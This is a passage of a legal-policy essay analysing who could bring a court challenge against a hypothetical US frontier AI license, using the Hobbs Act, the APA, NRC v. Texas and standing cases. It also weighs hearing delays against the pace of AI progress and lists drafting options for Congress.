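It is unclear who could challenge a final emergency order. If a hospital sued because the Secretary had suspended a model it relied on, the government could cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which milk consumers challenged federal orders that affected milk prices. The statute let milk handlers, the firms that buy from farmers, object to the orders and then go to court, but it did not mention consumers. The Supreme Court inferred that Congress had meant to bar consumers from challenging the orders in court. The FRONTIER Act likewise provides a hearing only for the developer.

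The hospital would have the better argument, though. The bill gives the Washington court jurisdiction over "any civil action seeking judicial review" of an emergency order, without limiting who may bring one. The same section says that "a frontier developer" may sue over restrictions the government imposes outside the emergency procedure. A court could reasonably conclude that the drafters would have named developers in the emergency provision too if they had meant to let only developers sue.

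The FRONTIER Act also rules out the kind of late challenge that *McLaughlin* allows under the Hobbs Act. Under the Act, "the validity of a final order may not be reexamined" when the government sues to enforce it.

### What happens if Congress leaves out a review clause

*NRC v. Texas* interprets the Hobbs Act and Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, and neither statute covers AI. If Congress created a frontier AI license without including rules for court challenges, the APA would normally govern them. The APA defines "license" broadly, to include an agency's permit, approval, registration or "other form of permission." A person aggrieved by a final licensing decision could sue in a federal district court, usually in Washington or near home.

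The plaintiff would not need to have intervened before the agency. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that people suing under the APA need not first use an agency's internal appeals unless a statute requires it, or unless the agency's rules require it and suspend the decision during the appeal. Judges might still refuse to consider arguments that were not raised before the agency (issue exhaustion), but a plaintiff could sue without having been a party to the proceeding.

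Challengers would also have much longer to sue. The general limit for suits against the federal government is six years (28 U.S.C. § 2401), and under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the six years start when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. The Court let Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. If an agency licensed a model in 2028 and the license first injured a new business in 2034, the business would have until 2040 to sue. A rancher who bought land beside the Texas storage site after the deadline to intervene had no similar chance to sue.

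| | APA default | Hobbs Act with a clause like Section 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Any person aggrieved | The applicant and admitted intervenors, if aggrieved |
| First court | District court | Court of appeals |
| Deadline | Six years from the injury | 60 days from the order |
| Joining the agency's proceeding first | Not required | Required |

A developer would probably dislike the default, since it could invest in a licensed model for years and then be sued by someone who had never objected. So the industry would have a strong reason to ask for a review clause, and the drafters would have to decide who could sue under it.

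Congress can override this default by expressly excluding APA review, as it did in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for most of the Commerce Department's export decisions. A court can also infer an exclusion, as in the milk case. A licensing law that gave only the developer a hearing and a right to sue would give a court grounds to infer that outsiders cannot sue, even without an express bar.

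### Five questions to ask of a licensing law

To work out whether the party rule would apply to a hypothetical licensing law, ask these questions in order:

1. **Must an agency approve the model before the developer can train or release it?** If not, there is no license to contest, though the agency may make other decisions that someone could challenge.
2. **Has Congress excluded court review?** If so, an outsider has at most a constitutional claim or a claim that the agency acted wholly beyond its powers.
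3. **Does a special review clause cover the license?** If not, the APA default applies.
4. **Does that clause let only a "party" sue?** If it lets any "person" who is aggrieved sue, an outsider need not have joined the agency's proceeding, unless the law separately requires it.
5. **How does an outsider become a party?** If the law requires formal admission, as Section 189 does, the full rule in *NRC v. Texas* applies. If the agency only takes comments, commenting may be enough.

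The rule would not apply under the U.S. Senate testing bill, because the Energy Department would not approve models. Nor would it apply to developers under the FRONTIER Act, which would license auditors but not developers. The Act has no review clause for auditor licenses, so the APA default would apply. A rejected auditor could sue in a district court, and so could a competitor harmed by a license, if its interest was one that Congress meant to protect.

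Two clauses in a law do most of the work, and Congress can include either one without the other:

| | No admission clause | Admission clause like Section 189 |
|---|---|---|
| **No review clause** | A person aggrieved can sue | A person aggrieved can normally still sue without joining the hearing |
| **Only a "party aggrieved" may sue** | Some participation is required, and a comment may be enough | Only the applicant and admitted intervenors can sue |

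The case in the lower left is the hardest to predict, because the justices left open whether an agency's own intervention rules can have the same effect as Section 189. An outsider whom the agency had refused to admit could point to the APA's definition of "party," which includes someone "properly seeking and entitled as of right to be admitted." The definition applies only to the part of the APA on agency procedure, so it wouldn't bind a court reading another statute, but it would support an argument that an outsider who was wrongly refused is still a party.

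Congress could also impose the party requirement without using the word "party," and a legislator who read only the bill could easily miss it. For example, a licensing bill might provide that courts may review the agency's orders "in the manner prescribed in chapter 158 of title 28." That chapter contains the Hobbs Act, so the reference would impose a 60-day deadline, send challenges to a court of appeals and allow only a "party aggrieved" to seek review. Section 189 refers to the Hobbs Act in the same way for NRC licenses.

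Whether Congress copied the phrase "party aggrieved" into an AI licensing law or incorporated the Hobbs Act by reference, courts would probably give the phrase the meaning it had in *NRC v. Texas*. They generally assume that when Congress reuses language the Supreme Court has interpreted, it accepts that interpretation. Challengers in 2025 could argue that the meaning of "party" in the 1950 law was unsettled, but that argument would be hard to make about a law passed after the decision.

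### Why the choice of agency matters

If Congress gave frontier AI licensing to an existing agency, the judicial review provisions that already cover that agency might apply. This would depend on which statute contains the new license as well as on who issues it.

The NRC is the clearest example, though a hypothetical one, because none of the bills described here would involve it in AI. If Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to require an NRC license for frontier AI models, and listed the new license in Section 189, the party rule would apply in full. If Congress gave the NRC the same job in a separate law with no review clause, the rule would not apply, because the Hobbs Act covers only NRC orders reviewable under Section 189.

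A drafter is more likely to trigger the rule by accident with a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Hobbs Act automatically covers most FCC orders under the Communications Act. It would also cover orders on an AI license added to the Communications Act, unless Congress put that license on the separate list for broadcast and similar licenses, where nonparties can challenge decisions. Without a clause on admitting parties, the FCC's own procedures would determine who counted as a party.

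The NRC and the Energy Department both inherited work from the old Atomic Energy Commission, but the Hobbs Act covers the licensing work, which went to the NRC. So if Congress turned the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program at the Energy Department into a license and added no review clause, the APA default would apply. Without a review clause, the default would also apply to licenses from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, because no existing review statute mentions such a department.

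If the Commerce Department issued the license, APA coverage would depend on which law Congress used to create it. A license in a new, freestanding law would fall under the APA by default. If Congress instead added the license to the Export Control Reform Act, that law's existing exclusion could bar APA suits by both developers and outsiders. In that case the party rule wouldn't matter, because even a party would have no ordinary right to sue.

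### Duties that produce no license

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois legislators passed a frontier model safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

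A developer that publishes a framework under the California law does not need the state to approve it, so a critic who thinks the framework is weak has no license or approval to challenge. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, but that dispute is between the state and the developer. The federal APA and the Hobbs Act cover only federal agencies, so even if a state created an AI license, that state's law would decide who could contest it.

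The FRONTIER Act would create similar federal duties. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If a developer reported ten days late and the Commerce Department did nothing, a customer harmed by the delay would have no order to challenge, and *Heckler* would make it hard to force the department to act. The bill gives the power to seek penalties to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who opt in, not to customers. It would also prevent states from adding new duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

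The bill's registration requirement looks more like a license. Large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the APA's definition of a license includes a registration. But the statement covers details such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the department does not have to find that a model is safe before accepting it. An opponent could perhaps challenge the department for accepting an incomplete statement, but not for allowing a dangerous model onto the market.

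Outsiders would have more to contest in the regulations. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum standards for safety frameworks and would allow increases in the size thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. The public could comment on each proposed rule. The bill has no judicial review clause for these rules, so someone harmed by a final rule could sue under the APA without having been a party to an agency proceeding.

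## Who could contest a frontier AI license

Suppose Congress creates an AI Licensing Office and forbids anyone to release a frontier model without the Office's approval. A hypothetical developer, Alder, applies to release a new model that customers will use over the internet. The Office publishes a summary of the application, takes written comments and decides.

Seven challengers want to take the decision to court:

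- Alder itself, if the Office refuses the license (the other six object because the Office granted it)
- a rival developer, which expects to lose customers and complains that the Office put its own model through harder tests
- an open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its models' weights for free, and which fears that the Office's reasons for approving Alder's locked-up model will sink its own next application
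- a state attorney general, whose state requires an outside audit before a frontier model's release, a law that Alder's federal license overrides
- a safety group, which thinks the Office did too little to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon
- a union of customer service workers, whose employers plan to replace them with the model
- a member of the public, who has followed the news about the model and is afraid of it

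All six outsiders sent in comments on time. Their chances depend on how Congress wrote the law, and there are four versions to compare:

- a silent statute, with no review clause, so that the APA governs
- an admission statute, under which only a "party aggrieved" may sue and outsiders become parties as they do at the NRC, by showing an affected interest and offering an admissible contention
- an applicant-only statute, under which only a "party aggrieved" may sue and the law provides a hearing for the applicant but for nobody else
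- a comment statute, under which anyone who commented and is "adversely affected" may sue

| Challenger | Silent statute | Admission statute | Applicant-only statute | Comment statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival developer | Close call | Probably not | Probably not | Close call |
| Open-weight developer | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
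| State attorney general | Probably | Probably, with an admissible contention | Close call | Probably |
| Safety group | Only through an injured member | Only through an injured member, with an admissible contention | Close call, even with an injured member | Only through an injured member |
| Union | Close call | Probably not | Probably not | Close call |
| Member of the public | No | No | No | No |

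The choice of statute matters most to the state and to a safety group that has an injured member. It makes no difference to the frightened member of the public, because the Constitution requires an injury and Congress cannot waive that requirement. Drafters of a comment statute should also name the applicant expressly, since an applicant files an application rather than a comment.

### Harm without neighbors

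Fasken never had trouble showing that the Texas license might harm it, because the fuel would sit near its land. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two planned nuclear plants had standing because the plants would warm the lakes they used and release small amounts of radiation. The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether fear of an accident would have been enough.

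A model has no site of this kind. The data center that runs it has neighbors, who may suffer from noise or a strained power supply, but the Office licenses the model, not the building, and the data center would probably stay open if Alder lost. People who object to an AI license therefore need to show some other injury. The main guide to what counts is the Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 decision in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*.

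The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed its limits on mifepristone, an abortion drug. In 2016, for example, it extended approved use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten and cut the required doctor visits from three to one. Doctors and medical associations who opposed abortion sued, although they neither prescribed nor used the drug. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Texas* opinion a year later, held that they had no standing.

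He explained that anyone the government directly regulates can nearly always sue, which covers Alder. Someone who objects to the regulation of others must show a predictable chain of events from the government's action to their own injury. Courts regularly find such a chain for a regulated company's competitors, suppliers, customers and neighboring property owners. They reject chains that have too many steps or depend on guesses about what independent people will do.

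The doctors predicted that they would have to spend time treating patients with complications. Kavanaugh replied that if this were enough, firefighters could sue over relaxed building codes. A hospital's computer security staff would be in much the same position if they sued over Alder's license, expecting more AI-assisted break-ins. A hospital that criminals had already attacked with an earlier Alder model would have a better case, though the government would still argue that the criminals, not the license, caused the harm.

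The medical associations also pointed to the money they had spent on studies and petitions. The Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." A safety group could therefore spend a million dollars testing Alder's model and still lack standing. The result would be different if the government acted against the group itself. In April 2026 the Supreme Court let a charity, First Choice, challenge a state attorney general's demand for information about its donors, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By the same logic, a safety group could contest a subpoena for the names of its sources inside Alder, but this wouldn't let it contest Alder's license.

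The group's best route is to sue through a member with an injury of their own. This may become harder, since Justice Thomas wrote separately in the mifepristone case that he had "serious doubts" about letting associations sue over their members' injuries. If the Court agreed with him, unions and safety groups would have to find individuals willing to be plaintiffs.

The worst harms are the hardest to sue over in advance, because they threaten nearly everyone. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, nobody could show beforehand that they in particular were likely to be hurt soon. Large groups have sometimes tried to solve this problem by multiplying a small individual risk by their membership. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, because an expert put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in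 200,000 and the group had nearly half a million members. Three years later, the Supreme Court rejected a similar probability argument in a case about national forests. A safety group would have a more basic problem, because there is no accepted figure for the risk from a particular model.

Arguing that nobody else could sue would not help the group. Kavanaugh rejected that argument too, and wrote that some issues may be left to the political process.

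Later cases have made it a little easier for challengers to get into court. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), five justices let a congressman challenge the counting of late-arriving mail ballots without showing that they might make him lose the election. They reasoned that he had lost a fair "chance to compete for the prize that the rules define." Re's *Standing in and after Bost* suggests that this reasoning may loosen standing for competitors generally. Alder's rival could try the same argument, since it complains that the Office did not hold both companies to the same rules. But the majority was writing about candidates for office, and a court could easily confine the decision to elections.

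Justice Barrett, joined by Justice Kagan, relied on a different ground in *Bost*. The congressman had paid poll watchers, as candidates normally do, and she thought that cost was an injury. Re notes that this is hard to reconcile with *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), under which people generally cannot base standing on money they chose to spend guarding against an uncertain threat. Only two justices have supported Barrett's view so far, but if it spread, a hospital that bought the extra defenses any careful hospital would buy after a powerful model's release might have standing.

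### The close calls

The rival developer has an obvious injury, because a competitor's license will reduce its sales. Its difficulty is the zone-of-interests test, under which it must show that a law about AI safety arguably protects companies from competition.

The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Envirocare of Utah, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999). Envirocare was the first company the NRC had licensed to dispose of certain radioactive waste from other sites. When two competitors applied to do the same, Envirocare asked for hearings and complained that the Commission was holding them to easier standards. The Commission refused to admit Envirocare, and the court agreed that the Commission need not count a purely commercial interest as an "interest" under Section 189. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act partly to increase competition, and the Commission feared that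 companies would use hearings as a "dilatory tactic" against each other.

The court assumed that Envirocare might well have had standing to sue, but held that the Commission could still keep it out of the hearing. *Envirocare v. NRC Increases Agency Discretion to Deny Administrative Intervention* (Jordan, 2000) identified this gap between standing to sue and standing to join a hearing as one of the decision's main contributions to the law. Combined with the party requirement, the gap means that under an admission statute the Office could keep Alder's rivals out of both the hearing and court. *Envirocare* rested on *Chevron* deference, which courts no longer give, so a court reading a new AI law would have to decide for itself what "interest" meant. It might reach the same result if the law was plainly about safety.

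Under the silent and comment statutes, the rival would need an interest within the zone but not the Office's permission. In 1940 the Supreme Court let a radio station appeal the license of a nearby competitor, even though the Communications Act did not protect stations from competition. The Court reasoned that a rival might be the only one with enough at stake to point out the agency's legal mistakes. In 1988, however, the D.C. Circuit turned away waste treatment companies that wanted stricter environmental rules to gain business. Alder's rival could cite the 1940 case, and the government could cite the 1988 case.

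The open-weight developer has a weaker claim because the Office has not yet done anything to it. The D.C. Circuit held in 1998 that the possibility that an agency will later use a decision as precedent is not an injury, however likely the later case. The developer would have to wait until the Office refused its own application, and could then sue as easily as Alder. If it also sold a service that ran its models for customers, it could sue as a competitor, with the same chances as the rival.

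The Office could still let the open-weight developer into an NRC-style hearing. The D.C. Circuit has pointed out that agencies may admit people who could never sue in federal court. The developer would then be a party but not "aggrieved," so it could submit evidence to the Office but could not appeal.

The state attorney general has the strongest case of the outsiders, but only because the license overrides a state law. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit let states challenge a federal policy on airline advertising because it overrode their laws. A state that merely feared for its residents would probably lose, since states generally cannot sue the federal government on their citizens' behalf. It could not count on its policing costs either, because the Supreme Court warned in 2023 that such indirect costs make a weak basis for standing. Under an admission statute, the state would need a contention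 as well. Objecting that the license overrides its law would not dispute anything in Alder's application, so the state would also have to find a flaw in the safety case.

The union can cite a 2019 decision in which the D.C. Circuit let Save Jobs USA, an association of technology workers, challenge a rule that allowed the spouses of some visa holders to work. The court held that increased competition for the association's members' jobs was a sufficient injury. Alder's model would also compete for jobs, and employers have already announced their plans, so the resulting harm is predictable. But a law about catastrophic risk may not protect jobs. Congress could settle that question by telling the Office to consider employment.

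The applicant-only statute raises a question *NRC v. Texas* left open: when is commenting enough to make someone a party? The state and the safety group could rely on *Water Transport*, the case of the invited protest, because the Office invited comments and only Alder could have a hearing. The government would answer that Congress deliberately reserved the hearing for the applicant, as it did for the milk handlers in *Block*.

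If the government won that argument, an outsider might try an ultra vires suit. The *Texas* challengers lost partly because they could have petitioned to intervene, an option these outsiders would not have. But the U.S. Supreme Court also ruled out such suits where Congress has foreclosed all other forms of review, and the outsider would still have to show that the Office violated a specific prohibition. An outsider might meet that standard if the Office licensed Alder without a test that Congress had made a condition of every license, but not if the Office ran the test badly.

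People other than Alder may also want to contest a refusal, such as a software company that had planned to sell a product built on the new model. In *FDA v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co* (2025), which the Supreme Court decided two days after *NRC v. Texas*, retailers wanted to challenge the FDA's refusal to let a manufacturer sell a new tobacco product. The Tobacco Control Act allows suits by "any person adversely affected" by a refusal. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Tobacco Product Retailers Can Challenge FDA Marketing Denial* (2025), the Court held by 7 votes to 2 that this included the retailers because, like the manufacturer, they lost the chance to profit from sales. The Court presumes that the phrase has the same broad meaning in other statutes as in the APA, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Allows Tobacco Retailers to Petition for Review* (2025). The software company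 could therefore probably sue under the comment statute if it had commented, but under an admission statute it would have to join the hearing first.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

An NRC-style contention needs supporting facts, and most of a nuclear application is public. Alder's application would contain test results, training methods and descriptions of safeguards, which Alder would have good reasons to hide from competitors and attackers.

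METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. METR is an independent evaluator of AI models, and Anthropic, a leading developer, gave it extensive access so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything not already public. It let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers." METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

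If METR had filed those conclusions as an NRC contention, the board might well have rejected them for lack of support. Most challengers would be in a far weaker position than METR. A safety group working from the Office's public summary might not know which tests Alder had run. That would also make standing hard to prove, because the group could hardly show that a model was likely to injure one of its members without knowing what the model could do.

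The NRC deals with a smaller version of this problem. When an application contains sensitive information, its usual procedure lets a would-be intervenor ask for access within 10 days of the hearing notice. The would-be intervenor must show that it will probably have standing and that it needs the material, and must agree to keep it secret. This works reasonably well for a rancher or an environmental group, but it would work badly for Alder's rival, which could understand the documents better than other challengers and is the one Alder would least want to read them.

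If the Office published a list of required tests and Alder's summary left one out, the safety group could file a contention of omission without seeing any confidential results. Alder could then end the dispute by running the test, which might be all the group wanted.

### How far AI moves during a hearing

The Texas license lasts 40 years, so the outcome of a dispute that took several years could still matter. A frontier model may be out of date within a year or two, before a dispute of that length is resolved.

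One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would double about 3.3 times (12 ÷ 3.6) during a 12-month hearing, growing about tenfold (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The table applies the same arithmetic to other periods.

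| Period | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60-day hearing | 2 months | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| The NRC's target for its simplest cases | 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| The NRC's Standard track | 262 days | 2.4 | 5 times |
| The NRC's target for most cases | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| From ISP's license to the ruling on Fasken's exclusion | 16 months | 4.4 | 22 times |

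These figures are extrapolations that assume the recent trend continues, and they describe the length of mostly software tasks rather than how dangerous a model is. The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error of up to 10 percent in the 3.6-month figure would put growth over 12 months between about 8 and 13 times.

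The meaning of a tenfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work shows much less progress. He found that, for tasks models complete 80 percent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, a year-long hearing would matter less in practice than the table suggests, though it would still be long for a product that developers replace so often.

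If Alder had to wait for the hearing to end, it would release its model into a market full of newer ones. If it could release the model at once, few people might still be using it by the time of the ruling. A court might then dismiss the case as moot, although courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties and always end too soon for review. If the license covered downloadable weights, a successful challenge would achieve little, because no court can recall copies that people have already made, whereas ISP could move its casks.

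Developers also update their models often. Section 189 provides for hearings on license amendments, so a law that copied it could let opponents demand a new hearing for every update that needed the Office's approval. The Office would have to decide which updates were big enough to need approval, and that decision would soon end up in court as well.

### Favoritism and obstruction

When access to the courts is narrow, a refused applicant can still sue, but a wrongly granted license may go unchallenged. This gives an agency a reason to favor applicants in general. In AI, the greater worry is favoritism toward particular applicants, because a license to release the most capable models would be worth a great deal and only a few companies could compete for one. If nobody outside a politically connected company could challenge its license, an Office that treated the company leniently would have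 little to fear from the courts.

Alder's right to sue over a refusal also protects it less than it appears to. A court that found the refusal unlawful would normally send the application back for another decision, and a year or more might have passed by then. The Office could do similar damage by delaying its decision. The APA lets people sue over unreasonable delay, but courts give agencies a lot of time. So narrow access would leave regulators with considerable power over the companies they disliked as well as the ones they favored.

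A danger of broad access is that an incumbent with a licensed model could object to every newcomer's application and profit from the delay even if it lost every objection. The NRC estimates that a petitioner would spend about $577,000 to fight a case from start to finish. That is a small sum for a leading AI developer but a large one for a safety group, and a small applicant would also have to pay for its own defense. An incumbent barred from hearings because it is a competitor might pay a friendly association to object in its place.

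Envirocare may have wanted to burden its competitors, as the Commission suspected. But it also claimed that the agency was holding newcomers to a lower standard, and a competitor that has just been through the same process is well placed to notice that. By excluding Envirocare, the Commission guarded against abuse of the hearing but also lost a well-informed critic.

Obstruction is easier to control than favoritism. Congress could let a license take effect while the hearing continued, exclude purely commercial objections and set short deadlines. These measures would not help against favoritism, which someone must be able to challenge in court. It would make sense to give that right to challengers who gain nothing from delay itself. A state or a public official is less likely to gain from delay than a rival developer.

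### What drafters could add

Automatic party status for states would do the most to fill the gap. States have lawyers and answer to voters, and they would no longer have to get a contention accepted in order to join. But unlike a nuclear site, a model has no host state, so all fifty could join. Some would do so for political reasons, and a state that is home to a large developer might join to protect it. States would also still need to show an injury to appeal in court, so a state with no law or property at stake could take part in the hearing but could not appeal.

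A public advocate would be a government lawyer whose job was to argue against applications that looked unsafe. Congress requires something similar in postal cases, where an officer of the Postal Regulatory Commission represents the general public. The advocate could see confidential material and would not be a competitor, but might become timid if the Office controlled the advocate's budget. Congress would also have to explicitly authorize the advocate to sue. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that a Labor Department official who disagreed with a benefits ruling was not "adversely affected or aggrieved" by it, because those words do not normally cover an agency acting as a regulator. Even with that authorization, the president might resist having one part of the executive branch sue another.

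Paying intervenors would help groups that have good objections but no money. In utility cases, California reimburses participants who make a substantial contribution to the decision. This test discourages weak objections, but groups must cover their own costs until the case is over. Someone also has to decide who deserves payment, and applicants would resent a fee that funded their opponents. Congress has long barred the NRC from paying intervenors.

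Secrecy would be much less of an obstacle if cleared outside lawyers and experts could read the full application under an order forbidding them to tell their clients what was in it. The federal government already does this in trade cases, where lawyers for one company see confidential figures from its competitors. A safety group could then support a contention with real test results. Its own staff, who might understand the results best, still could not see them, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A leak could also be more harmful than in trade cases, which mostly involve prices and costs, because a description of how to get past a model's safeguards could endanger the public.

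Quick appeals of refusals to admit a challenger would matter more for AI than they do for nuclear sites. Congress could give an excluded petitioner 10 days to go to court and require the court to rule within 30, before the license took effect. It could also start the period for challenging the license on the day of that ruling, which would fix the timing problem that Fasken would have faced if it had won. But every applicant would risk waiting an extra 40 days, and judges would have to rule on technical objections in a hurry. If a court missed its deadline, it would also be unclear whether the license could take effect.

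Congress could give party status to commenters, which would bring the admission and applicant-only statutes close to the comment statute. The Office could no longer decide who might sue it, and a small group could preserve its right to sue by sending a letter. The injury requirement would still keep out most commenters. But investors would have less certainty, and courts would often have a thin record on disputed facts. AI also makes it easy to produce thousands of comments. Issue exhaustion would help a little, though the Office would still have to read them all.

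Deadlines would limit obstruction and keep the hearing relevant. On the same extrapolation, time horizons would grow by about half with a 60-day limit, instead of tenfold. But a short hearing favors whoever is already prepared, usually the applicant or a large rival. The drafters would also have to decide what happens when the Office runs out of time. If the license issues automatically, an understaffed Office will approve models it hasn't finished checking, but if the application fails, anyone who can slow the Office down can block a competitor.
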